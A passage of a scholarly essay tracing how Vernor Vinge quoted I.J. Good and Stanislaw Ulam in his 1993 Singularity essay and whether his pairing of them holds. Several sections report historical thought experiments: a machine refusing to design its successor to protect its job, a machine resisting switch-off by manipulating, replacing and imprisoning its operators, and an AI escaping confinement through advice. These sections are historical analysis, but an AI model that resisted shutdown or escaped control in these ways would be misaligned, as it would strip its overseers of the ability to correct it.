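Here I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which the clue W multiplies the probability of D. For example, two independent clues that each multiply a memory's probability by 20 raise it from 1 in 1,000 to 40 per cent. Good suggests that the brain stores these quantities physically, as subassemblies that two assemblies share. Real clues are seldom independent, so the full equation needs extra terms for their interactions. He thinks the brain's near-magical power of recall comes largely from its skill in handling these interactions. Neurons conduct signals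 too slowly for the brain to try memories one at a time, so it must search many at once.

Good treats meaning as a way to save space. If every proposition can be expressed in a hundred different statements and the brain stores each statement separately, linking two propositions would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links. A brain that stores the meaning needs only one. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to need to save space in the same way, so he thought its designers could not ignore semantics. They would not have to solve every problem of semantics, though, because the network could learn much of it from reward and punishment, as a child does.

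Good's machine would be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time, and tiny radio transmitters and receivers might connect its artificial neurons. The strength of a connection would depend on how accurately the transmitter and receiver were tuned to each other. The machine would also have a large conventional computer to use, and perhaps artificial limbs, so that a human teacher could educate it more easily. Good thought most of the difficulty would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. Until people built an ultraintelligent machine, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, and his main example was chess.

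Good offers no blueprint and says the machine will not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". Virginia Tech reprinted Good (1965) in 2005, and its catalogue record for the reprint uses the paper's opening paragraphs as the abstract. These paragraphs cover human survival, the subassembly theory and neural circuitry. Their closest reference to the intelligence explosion is a remark that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines.

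Skipping the brain theory doesn't distort the argument for an explosion, which would apply equally to a machine of some other design. But someone who knows only Vinge's extract would wrongly expect an essay on runaway machines, when Good spends most of his pages on memory and meaning. The web text at least puts the dots on a separate line, which suggests a long gap. The copy that appears to follow the magazine puts both passages in one paragraph with the dots between them, so a reader would assume that only a sentence or two was missing.

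### The sentence from the conclusions

Good puts the word "conclusions" in quotation marks and writes that they are "primarily the opinions of the writer", as they must be in a paper on this subject at that date. He introduces the forecast with "In the writer's opinion then:", and Vinge starts quoting just after the colon. Little is lost by the omission, because "more probable than not" is already cautious, but anyone who criticises Good for a failed prediction should know that he labelled it as opinion.

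Vinge ends the sentence with a full stop where Good has a comma. Good goes on to explain why the machine will be the last invention people need to make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion.'" Vinge's quotation omits this reason, but the first passage has already supplied it, so the argument is still complete. The full stop is still wrong by the usual standards of quotation, because nothing shows the reader that Good's sentence continues.

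The most important cut is the sentence after that, in which Good writes that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way". Vinge's definition of the Singularity has two parts, greater-than-human intelligence and the failure of human forecasts, and the extract he prints covers only the first. The missing sentence comes close to the second, as does a question in Good's introduction, where he asks "who am I to guess" what principles later machines will use. "Unimaginable" may be just a strong adjective, and Good never develops the thought into a claim about the limits of prediction, but the sentence is still the paper's best support for Vinge's use of Good as a forerunner.

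Joining the passages also makes Good's condition about docility seem to apply to both. In section 2, he says the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention we need to make, provided it is docile, but he repeats the claim in his conclusions without that condition. Vinge's quotation therefore makes Good look somewhat more concerned about control than he does in his own summary.

### Good's argument step by step

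Good spreads his argument over three parts of the paper. Put in order, it runs as follows:

| Step | Good's claim | In Vinge's extract? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. | No |
| 2 | By definition, such a machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. | Yes |
| 3 | Designing machines is one of those activities. | Yes |
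| 4 | The machine could therefore design even better machines. | Yes |
| 5 | An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. | Yes |
| 6 | The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. | Yes |
| 7 | If people could build a machine of human intelligence, double the cost would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. | No |
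| 8 | The machine's value would be immense, though it might be negative. | No |
| 9 | People will more likely than not build one in the twentieth century. | Yes |
| 10 | The explosion will transform society unimaginably. | No |

Vinge's quotation includes all of Good's reasoning from the definition to the explosion. It omits nearly everything about why anyone should build the machine, starting with the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good was arguing for building it. Vinge does not misquote him on this point, but his readers learn about the explosion without the hopes that led Good to discuss it.

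The weakest inference is from a better designer to an explosion. "Even better machines" could mean machines better than people can design, which is all the definition guarantees, or machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, which an explosion requires. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it should be able to design a better one, because it is a far better designer than they are. This still assumes that better designs exist and that each new machine is better specifically at design.

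A passage in the middle of the paper gives some support here. Good's guess is that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might become ultraintelligent through education, and that a much more carelessly designed one of 10¹³ components might do just as well. If people first reached ultraintelligence with the larger machine, it could look for a design with one ten-thousandth as many components, which would leave a lot of room for early improvement. But Good does not use the figures this way, and they do not show that improvement would continue once the machine had found the efficient design.

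Good does answer an objection about motive. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and he replies that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This addresses the fear of being replaced, but it assumes that the machine wants to improve.

Good offers no comparable defence of the condition about docility. People would not need to know in advance how to control the machine, since it would tell them, but it would already have to be cooperative. Good does not explain how people could recognise bad advice from something far more intelligent than themselves. His only proposal for shaping the machine's behaviour is to educate it partly by reward and punishment, which he recommends as a way to make it learn. He never discusses whether this would also make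 it obedient.

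## Working out which sources Vinge had read

Vinge quotes Ulam exactly and Good almost exactly, so the words must ultimately have come from the printed originals. He could have copied the passages from the two volumes himself or found them in somebody else's book. He doesn't explain in the essay how he came across either one. His source list is the best place to look for clues, because he is unusually frank there about what he had seen and what he only remembered.

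### Evidence in the source list

In the web text, Vinge titles his source list "Annotated Sources [and an occasional plea for bibliographical help]". The clearest case of direct reading is *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress was coming to an end. Vinge thinks a world without superhuman intelligence would look much like the one Stent predicted. He adds that on page 137 Stent explicitly says the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his projections. Summaries of a book seldom include the author's exceptions to his own thesis, so Vinge had very probably read Stent himself.

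This is the only page number Vinge attaches to a particular claim. He gives none for the passages from Good and Ulam or for his other quotations, which include a sentence by the physicist Freeman Dyson and a phrase from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He would probably have left out the page numbers whether or not he had the originals, so their absence is almost no evidence either way.

Some entries contain details that Vinge could hardly have found without the book. For *The End of Man?*, a novel that the physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under a pen name, he gives an earlier English title and the copyright holders of both the original and the translation, which publishers print on the back of the title page. He had a 1961 paperback of a novel by Olaf Stapledon, and worked out from its foreword that Stapledon had probably written the novel before 1937. He also puts a question mark after the month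 in which a magazine began to serialise Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers*, which someone copying a finished reference would have no reason to add.

The entry for John Searle shows that Vinge did not always read a work in the place he cites. Vinge cites the journal that first published Searle's essay against thinking machines, then adds that *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology edited by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, reprints it with an excellent critique. In a revised text with 32 sources, he calls the anthology "my source for this reference". His references to Good and Ulam may likewise show only where the passages first appeared. But he did mention the anthology, and he also lists reprints of stories by Poul Anderson, Larry Niven and himself, so he would probably have listed a reprint of Good's paper or Ulam's article if he had read one. He might not have mentioned a book that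 only quoted a few lines.

Vinge is just as open about what people told him. He cites Charles Platt's remark about AI enthusiasts as a private communication. He cites a personal communication from Kurt Thearling for the 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker.

Two of the most technical entries in the list also came from the workshop. According to Vinge, the participants who thought single neurons might be very powerful "pointed to" an article by Michael Conrad and colleagues and a paper by S. Rasmussen and colleagues. He gives the full title and page range of each and may have looked them up, but he cites them as works other people relied on. A complete reference in his list therefore does not prove that he had read the work. This includes his reference to Good's paper, which gives the volume, editors, publisher and page range.

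Vinge seems to have quoted *Dune* from memory. He puts "a machine in the form of the mind of man" in quotation marks, but the commandment in Herbert's novel forbids a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". The passages he quotes from Good and Ulam come to about 160 words, and the only slip in the wording is a doubled "any". That is too much prose to remember so exactly, so Vinge must have had both passages in writing.

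### The 2003 note on Good's paper

Vinge went back to Good's paper ten years after the essay. In a note to the annotated version, he writes, "In preparing these annotations, I took a close look at this paper." He found it "even more insightful" than the passage he had quoted. He mentions Good's idea of a symbiosis between people and machines, particularly his proposal for chess teams of humans and computers. Good had also thought of shuffling the starting positions, which would make memorised openings useless. Vinge adds that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had discussed this idea too, citing a 1998 interview.

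Vinge had himself proposed human-computer chess teams in the 1993 essay, as a project in intelligence amplification. He wrote that programs could already beat almost all human players, and asked how much work anyone had done on what a human could achieve with such a program. He thought that allowing mixed teams into tournaments would encourage research on intelligence amplification, just as allowing computers in had encouraged research on AI. He didn't mention Good there, though he had quoted him earlier in the essay.

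If Vinge had known about Good's proposal, he would probably have mentioned it. In the item just before the one on chess, he praises the computer artist Karl Sims for work in the direction Vinge recommends. Good's proposal would also have helped Vinge's case, because it showed that the man who predicted the intelligence explosion took cooperation between humans and computers seriously.

The resemblance goes beyond chess. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes Good's remark that the machine is better at fast, accurate calculation and that "man has the advantage in imagination". Vinge bases his first project on the same division of labour. He wants programs to use human intuition in hill-climbing problems. In these problems, a computer looks for the best solution by making repeated small improvements. If the site keeps the paper's order, Good's remark comes after his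 definition of the ultraintelligent machine, so anyone who read from the definition through to the conclusions would have seen it.

In 2003, the year of the annotations, the online magazine *Strange Horizons* published an interview in which Jayme Lynn Blaschke asked Vinge whether his idea of the singularity had changed. Vinge went over its history and said, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper" that does "a very clear-cut job with these ideas". "Discovered" is an odd word for a paper he had quoted ten years before, unless the close look had felt like a first reading. But he had just mentioned his 1966 story and his first use of the word "singularity" in 1982, so he may only have meant that he discovered Good after those.

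Vinge dates the paper to "the early 1960s" in the interview, although his source list has 1965. The earlier date is more accurate for the ideas, since Good had a draft by 1963. Vinge may have got the earlier date from his recent reading, or he may have been speaking casually.

The annotated version contains another sign that somebody had gone back to the paper. Inside the quotation, after "left far behind", it has the words "[cites three of his earlier papers]", where the web text has nothing. Good gives only three reference numbers there, so whoever wrote the gloss must have checked the list at the end of the paper to see that all three works were Good's own. "Papers" is loose, since one is a book review. Given his note, Vinge is the most likely author of the gloss, although an editor of the anthology could have added it.

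### Whether Vinge used an extract in 1993

The missing credit for chess teams suggests that in 1993 Vinge knew little of Good's paper beyond the lines he quotes. The interview also suggests this, though less clearly. He could have been using someone else's extract or his own notes from years before. He could also have had the volume and read only parts of it.

Vinge's 1993 quotation from Good stops before the sentence about an "unimaginable" transformation of society. The omission is weak evidence that he worked from an extract and had never seen that sentence. He had looked closely at the paper by the time of the annotated version, and he still did not add it.

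The choice of passages is better evidence that he had the volume. They come from near the beginning and the end of the paper, where people often look when they want a quotation from a long technical paper. Vinge told *Locus* that he had "tried to look at precursors" for the NASA essay, so he had little reason to work through a theory of the brain. If he had relied on extracts instead, he would have needed either one that included both passages or two separate ones. His later phrase "a close look" also suggests that he had looked at the paper before, less closely.

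Vinge might even have read the whole paper in the 1960s, forgotten most of it, and taken the idea of chess teams from Good without remembering the source. He could just as easily have thought of it himself. He told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress reach the idea of the singularity "for the most part independently", and the idea of chess teams is much easier to reach.

So Vinge probably did not read the whole paper carefully shortly before writing the essay. It is slightly more likely that he looked hurriedly through the volume than that he used an extract, because a hurried look explains the two widely separated passages without assuming a document that nobody has identified.

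### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge also credits Good with an idea for which Vinge had no written source. The web text says that Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He raises it while imagining a world in which superhuman minds use humanlike ones for menial work. People in such a world would hope for kindness from the minds above them, and under the rule, they should show the same kindness to whatever is below them, such as animals or simpler machines.

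Vinge calls the Meta-Golden Rule wonderful and paradoxical, and says most of his friends don't believe it because its "game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". Under the ordinary golden rule, you treat an equal well and the equal can do the same for you. Suppose instead that A is far more intelligent than B, and B far more intelligent than C. Under the Meta-Golden Rule, B gives something up for C, which may be unable to return the favour, and hopes for good treatment from A, which has received nothing from B. The rule benefits B only if A follows it too, or watches how B treats C and rewards B for it. Vinge defends the rule only modestly, writing that if humans could follow it, that might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

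The source list has an entry for the rule under Good's name, but the entry cites no work by him. Vinge begins it with "Help! I can't find the source" and adds that he clearly recalls hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s. If he heard it in a lecture or a conversation, there may be no printed source.

Vinge had found some related writing on metalaw, a proposed body of law for dealings between humans and extraterrestrials, "through the help of the net". He names two writers on the subject, G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley, and cites Stine's article in the February 1980 issue of the science fiction magazine *Analog*. That article is too late to be what he remembered from the 1960s, and he lists it only as related.

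The rule does not appear in the copy of Vinge's essay that seems to follow the magazine version. It returns in the annotated version, but Vinge, whose recollection had been clear, now writes only "I believe I.J. Good had something to say about this", and adds that he can't find the reference. By then he had looked closely at the 1965 paper, so the rule is presumably not in it.

Good's essay "The social implications of artificial intelligence" is a more promising place to look, because its subject fits the rule and Good dated it 1963, which fits Vinge's memory. Until someone finds the rule in Good's writings, the attribution depends on Vinge's memory alone.

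Vinge admitted in the entry that he did not have the text, and he asked for help. He is therefore unlikely to have made up the details of his other references, even those he took from someone else.

### How Vinge might have found Ulam's sentence

Vinge wrote a note about rereading Good but never wrote one about rereading Ulam, so the evidence that he read Ulam's article is weaker. The exact wording shows that he had the sentence in writing. His citation is mostly right, with the correct volume, month and page range. It also specifies part 2 of the issue, a detail missing from the magazine copy and the annotated version. Vinge taught in a mathematics department, where the *Bulletin* would have been easy to get.

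Vinge calls Ulam's article "Tribute to John von Neumann", but its title, shown on the first page, is just von Neumann's name and dates. This mistake is the best reason to doubt that Vinge had the article in front of him. "Tribute" sounds like a description of the article, perhaps from an old note or from someone who had told him about it.

But Vinge also got titles wrong when he had probably seen the work. He calls Stapledon's *Star Maker* "The Starmaker", though he had read its foreword closely enough to work out a date. He also omits the first half of the title of Dyson's article "Time Without End: Physics and Biology in an Open Universe". A wrong title in his list is therefore only modest evidence that he had not seen the original.

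The version with 32 sources adds the dates of the Thinking Machines workshop and Penrose's first name, so Vinge had evidently gone over the list again, but Ulam's title is still wrong there and in the annotated version. He apparently never went back to the *Bulletin* to check it.

Nothing in the essay suggests that Vinge had read the rest of Ulam's article. He comments that von Neumann "appears" to have been thinking of normal progress, which he could have concluded from the quoted sentence alone. The article's remarks on automata are closer to Vinge's subject than the conversation is, yet he does not use them. But he may have left them out to keep his history short, since he gives only one example from the 1950s.

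In his 2008 interview with Orban, Vinge recalled Ulam's sentence loosely, describing von Neumann's vision of progress "going so fast that people can't understand it". Ulam's sentence doesn't mention understanding, so Vinge had moved the idea closer to his own definition of the Singularity. Orban had also just dated the concept to the 1940s and credited it to both von Neumann and Ulam, and Vinge does not correct him in the edited transcript. The interview took place fifteen years after the essay, so it is weak evidence of what Vinge had read in 1993, but it is a good reason not to rely on his interviews for what Ulam wrote.

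### Looking for an intermediary

If Vinge took either passage from another writer, that writer's text must have existed before the symposium at the end of March 1993. A source for the Ulam passage must include the opening words "One conversation centered on", which some people who quote the sentence leave out. A source for the Good passage must include both the condition about docility and the forecast from the conclusions, unless Vinge combined two texts.

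Many short extracts from Good's paper would fail these conditions. The version on organism.earth, for example, ends the first passage at "need ever make", before Good mentions docility. The Virginia Tech reprint came out too late for Vinge to have used. It also has only three pages, so it could not contain a continuous text from the definition of the machine to the conclusions. Gizmodo's description of Good's argument as "rarely left out of discussions" of AI and the Singularity applies to the period after Vinge's essay had spread, and is not evidence that writers quoted the argument as often before 1993.

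Shared mistakes are much better evidence of an intermediary than matching wording, which would not be enough to identify one because all accurate copies match each other. EncycloSearch, for instance, carries an encyclopedia text that reproduces the later part of Ulam's sentence exactly. A book from before 1993 would be a strong candidate if it called Ulam's article a "Tribute" or put a full stop after "need make" in Good's forecast.

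Vinge's own source list is a sensible place to start. It includes several books that appeared after both originals and deal with intelligence or the future of technology: Stent's book, *The Mind's I*, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Stent's book is worth checking first because Vinge knew it well and cites it directly after his comment on von Neumann. A book's presence on the list is no evidence that it quotes either passage, but checking its index for Good, Ulam and von Neumann would be a quick first test.

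Someone could also have given Vinge the passages. He thanks John Carroll of San Diego State University and Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems for discussing a draft with him. The help he got from "the net" probably came through Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups whose "group mind" he praises in the essay. If his question about the Meta-Golden Rule survives in a Usenet archive, the replies might show whether anyone also sent him quotations. But he credited Platt and Thearling for what they told him, so he would probably also have credited anyone who gave him one of his two main quotations.

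### How likely it is that Vinge read each source

These judgements apply to 1993 except where the table gives another date.

| Source | Evidence | Confidence that Vinge had read it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Stent, *The Coming of the Golden Age* | Vinge gives the page where Stent makes an exception to his own thesis | High |
| Alfvén, *The End of Man?* | He gives copyright details from inside the book | High |
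| Stapledon, *Star Maker* | He works out a date from the foreword | High |
| Searle's essay | He names *The Mind's I* as his source | High for the reprint, low for the journal |
| Herbert, *Dune* | He lists a particular edition but misquotes the commandment | Fairly high, though he probably quoted from memory |
| Conrad and colleagues; Rasmussen and colleagues | He cites them as works that people at the workshop pointed to | Low |
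| Platt; Thearling | He cites private or personal communications | None, because he cites no text |
| Good's Meta-Golden Rule | He recalls hearing about it in the 1960s and could not find a source | Very low |
| Good's 1965 paper, the quoted passages | The wording is almost exact, and the passages come from two distant sections | Moderate for the original, very high for some written copy |
| Good's 1965 paper as a whole | He proposes chess teams without crediting Good | Low |
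| Good's 1965 paper as a whole, by 2003 | He says he took a close look, and describes ideas outside the quotation | High |
| Ulam's article, the quoted sentence | The wording and most of the citation are exact, but the title is wrong | Moderate for the original, very high for some written copy |
| Ulam's article as a whole | He uses nothing else from it | Low |

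## What the pairing claims and whether it holds

Vinge makes a larger claim for von Neumann than for Good. He cites Ulam's sentence as his example of the "very few who saw it" in the 1950s, where "it" can only mean the Singularity. He credits people in the 1960s with recognising only "some of the implications" of superhuman intelligence, and Good with catching the essence of the runaway. Vinge never says that both men foresaw the event he was predicting, and he says nearly the opposite about von Neumann, but a reader who meets the quotations one after the other may conclude that they did.

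### Vinge's caveat about von Neumann

Right after the quotation, Vinge writes that von Neumann appears to be "still thinking of normal progress", whereas Vinge himself considers superhumanity the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he adds, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cites Stent's book on the end of progress for this, so in his view ordinary acceleration alone would lead to something close to the opposite of a Singularity. Vinge first presents von Neumann as someone who saw the event, but these comments leave von Neumann credited only with the word "singularity", which may have been Ulam's.

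The caveat also appears in the annotated version and in Vinge's slightly reworded copy of the essay, so differences between editions don't explain why a later writer would leave it out.

Vinge kept the distinction for at least fifteen years. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected critics' comments on the Singularity, and Vinge reduced his position to two statements in his reply. He said that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technology advances for a few more years, and that its existence would then cause forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

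Vinge (2005) separated the two forerunners in his slides for the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005. He listed Ulam's article among things to compare with the Singularity, along with the printing press, agriculture and fire. He listed Good's paper later, under possible routes to the Singularity, as reading on what happens if AI research succeeds. He was less careful with Ulam's wording, summarising the idea as progress becoming "incomprehensibly complex and rapid", though Ulam wrote nothing about comprehension. A note in the references still describes von Neumann as "using the term".

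Vinge linked his idea to von Neumann's most closely in his 2008 interview with Orban. He said the two differed in "what is making it happen". For him, the crux was making or becoming something smarter than humans, and if nobody did that, von Neumann's too-rapid progress "probably isn't going to happen" either. In 1993 he had treated the two ideas as different, but now he made von Neumann's depend on his own. If he was right, the pairing makes better sense, because Ulam's sentence describes an effect and Good's paragraph describes its cause.

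But neither Ulam nor Good makes that causal claim, and it is open to doubt. Progress could outrun understanding without any superhuman mind, because millions of people with ordinary computers produce more than anyone can follow.

### Better evidence about von Neumann

Von Neumann did write about machines that build better machines, though not in anything Vinge quotes. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk posted on the forum LessWrong, includes two relevant passages. In 1948 von Neumann argued that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even "construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he called this threshold a "critical size", beyond which the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing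 others more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself".

In the timeline, lukeprog judges that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The quoted lines certainly come closer than Ulam's sentence, but they leave out large steps. They concern complexity, and a more complex automaton need not be more intelligent. Von Neumann doesn't say there that machines would overtake people, or that each generation would arrive sooner than the last. Still, the 1949 lectures are better evidence than Ulam's obituary for treating him as a forerunner of Good. Vinge's caveat is right about the sentence he quoted, but probably too sweeping about von Neumann himself.

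The claim that "very few" saw the Singularity in the 1950s is plausible. According to the timeline, Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control. Good was lecturing on the subject by the end of 1958. Either would have been a better example than the one Vinge chose.

### Three ideas under one name

Later writers have often treated Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity as the same thing. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say that later authors, including Vinge, have called Good's intelligence explosion the "technological singularity". But Vinge's essay combines three ideas, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

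One idea is that progress may become too fast to follow. This wouldn't require machines that think, because more researchers and quicker communication might be enough.

Good's idea is a runaway process in which machines design better machines. Its speed depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit within two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. If every redesign takes twelve months, ten of them take ten years, and people might keep up. The lines Vinge quotes from Good are consistent with either case, but Vinge himself expects each round to come "on a still-shorter time scale".

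The remaining idea is that people living before the Singularity cannot know what comes after it. Runaway growth in intelligence doesn't guarantee this. A novice playing a chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can easily predict who will win. Vinge doesn't apply this limit on prediction strictly either, since late in the essay he forecasts that superhuman minds will communicate at very high bandwidth and that pieces of a self will be copied and merged.

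Good made similar forecasts. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagines a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thinks people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of "the baby Newton" for slightly more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow. The passage Vinge quotes originally cited this essay as reference 44, but his quotation omits the citation. In a note, Good defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, so by an explosion he partly means speed. The same note cites his 1951 review of Hartree, which makes it more likely that the review contains some form of the idea.

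Good then describes the world after the explosion. Curing disease would cause overpopulation, and efficient robots would cause unemployment. American and Russian machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, opening a route to world government. Good enjoyed this kind of speculation, and the summit is a joke that shouldn't be treated as strong evidence of his views, but he clearly didn't think the explosion made forecasting impossible.

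Julius Lukasiewicz drew that conclusion from Good's work before Vinge did. In a 1974 paper that lukeprog quotes, he echoes Good's opening sentence about human survival, then doubts that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

The three ideas are spread across the texts like this:

| Text | Progress too fast to follow | Runaway of machine design | Limit to prediction |
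|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam's sentence, 1958 | Ever-accelerating progress, but nothing about following it | No | At most a hint in the word "singularity" |
| Von Neumann's lectures, 1949, as quoted | No | In part: automata build more complex automata | No |
| Good's essay, 1962 | Yes, in science | Yes | No |
| Good's paper, 1965, the lines Vinge quotes | Only that machines leave human intelligence far behind | Yes | No |
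| Good's paper, 1965, elsewhere | No more than in the quoted lines | Yes | Briefly, in "unimaginable" and "who am I to guess" |
| Lukasiewicz, 1974, as quoted | No | Not described | Yes |
| Vinge's essay, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim that both men saw the Singularity therefore fails for von Neumann, at least on Ulam's evidence, and holds only in part for Good. Vinge first describes the essence of the Singularity as superhumanity and later as the "intellectual runaway," and Good's quotation fits either description. But neither quotation mentions the failure of human forecasting that led Vinge to call the event a singularity.

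### The charge that Good looked away

Vinge's complaint that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences" is true of the lines he quotes. Good identifies the problem of control when he adds the condition that the machine be docile, but he doesn't say what would happen if it weren't. The complaint is also mostly fair to the rest of the 1965 paper, but much less fair to Good's work as a whole.

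The 1959 paper is the printed version of a lecture Good gave at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. Most of it is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and Good discusses the explosion only on the last page of the text. He writes that once people have a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. Good says this could lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle it, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

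That states the problem better than Good's famous 1965 version, which asks for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. In the lecture he asks for a machine with the right aim, which would need less control. He doesn't explain how to give a machine an aim, but he does recommend a way to give people a chance to adapt. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, in which case the world might pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition. Vinge made a similar point in 2003, when he argued that a soft takeoff would leave more room for planning than a hard one.

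In the 1962 essay, Good says that the machines would have to be "properly 'motivated'". He wanted there to be only one eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. These are worries about control, but he never mentions extermination there. The essay also doesn't contain the Meta-Golden Rule, although it was the most promising place to look for it.

Good (1970) went much further in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. In the abstract, he emphasised both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In passages that lukeprog quotes from the paper, Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon was enough reason to start, because the repercussions would be enormous.

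He also considers the suggestion that people could switch the machine off. The machine might recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, and later imprisoned or executed. Good concludes that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving "helpful advice", and Good's machine had protected itself in much the same way 23 years earlier. The timeline nevertheless lists Vinge's case against confinement as a new idea of 1993, though the thought experiment about speed may well have been new.

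Good also considers what would be left if machines replaced people. If the machines were not conscious, their society might continue in complex and interesting ways, but no one would experience it. He gives such a world a utility of zero and thinks it preferable to human societies in which most people have lived in misery. This conclusion is disturbing, and one can object that the comparison leaves out every better future that people might have had.

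In 1982 Good was more hopeful again. He noted that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and suggested that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it about ethics. This plan has the same weakness as the docility condition, because people would have to trust the machine before they knew whether its values were sound.

Vinge's criticism fits the passage he quotes, but he directs it at Good himself, and anyone who reads only the essay will think that Good never considered the danger. Vinge names only one of Good's works. He could have corrected this impression in the annotated version, where the gloss inside the quotation cites three earlier papers by Good, including the lecture that uses the word "extermination", but he left the criticism unchanged.

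Vinge's reply to Good is weaker than it looks. He argues that the kind of machine Good describes would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, though the word "tool" doesn't occur in the lines he quotes from Good. Rabbits didn't design humans or choose what humans would want, whereas Good hoped that people would choose the aims of the first machines. Greater intelligence alone doesn't determine whom a machine will serve. Vinge also argues that competition would favour machines without such restrictions, and the dispute depends mainly on whether he is right about that.

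### Foresight or warning

Vinge uses the two quotations to show that others saw the Singularity coming, and puts them in the section that explains what it is. He discusses the dangers in the next section, which doesn't mention Ulam but cites Good as the source of the ultraintelligent machine that Drexler wanted to confine, and of the Meta-Golden Rule. Soon after the quotations, Vinge writes that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" in the following decades, which makes them seem ominous in retrospect. But he has just criticised Good for not following the danger through, so a writer who presents the 1965 passage as a warning can't cite Vinge in support.

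Vinge does not seem to have been collecting warnings, because his essay's 30 sources include nothing by Samuel Butler, Turing or Norbert Wiener, who gave plainer ones. Butler, a novelist, wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would become "the inferior race", and he urged war to the death against machines. Turing's remark about machines taking control is nearly as blunt. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote for years about the social dangers of automatic machines. The closest Vinge comes to Butler is Herbert's *Dune*, in which the ban on thinking machines follows the Butlerian Jihad, a war that many readers think is named after him. Later histories of AI risk often begin with Butler, Turing or Wiener, so Vinge's essay can have supplied only part of that canon.

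The quotations are also fairly weak evidence of foresight. Ulam's sentence and Good's paragraph are about different things, so they don't lend the forecast the support that two independent predictions of the same event would. Good's dates were also poor. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if people built one within the next 100 years, would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives roughly 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. His argument for a runaway may still be sound, but its age is no evidence of that, so readers have to judge it by its steps.

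### Who first put the passages together

The essay is the earliest text found so far that quotes Ulam's sentence and Good's paragraph together, but Vinge may not have been the first to pair them. The LessWrong timeline runs to 1993 and records no earlier pairing, but lukeprog calls it incomplete and limits it to new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. Ulam does not appear in it. A book from the 1970s or 1980s that quoted both men in a chapter on the future of technology would not have qualified for inclusion.

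By 1993, both passages had been in print for at least 28 years. One appeared in a mathematician's obituary and the other in a long technical paper on computing, so few people are likely to have known both. This makes an earlier pairing less likely but still possible. Finding one would require searching books and magazines on computing and the future published between 1965 and March 1993.

Others had the underlying ideas before Vinge. Good had described runaway growth in machine intelligence in 1958, and Ulam had applied the word "singularity" to human history in print the same year. By 1974, nine years before Vinge's column in *Omni*, Lukasiewicz had linked the two halves of Vinge's definition, an ultraintelligent machine and the failure of human prediction, though he didn't call the result a singularity.

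## How to tell whether a later writer copied from Vinge

Vinge copied Ulam's sentence exactly, so a researcher can't tell from an accurate quotation whether a later writer took it from the *Bulletin* or from Vinge. To show that the writer used Vinge's essay, the researcher needs a marker, which is something Vinge got wrong, cut or arranged in his own way that a person working from the originals would be unlikely to reproduce.

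A later writer may depend on Vinge only in part, by finding a passage in his essay and then looking up the original, or by reading the original but copying his reference. The sources of the wording and the reference are therefore best traced separately, for the Ulam quotation and again for the Good quotation.

### The procedure

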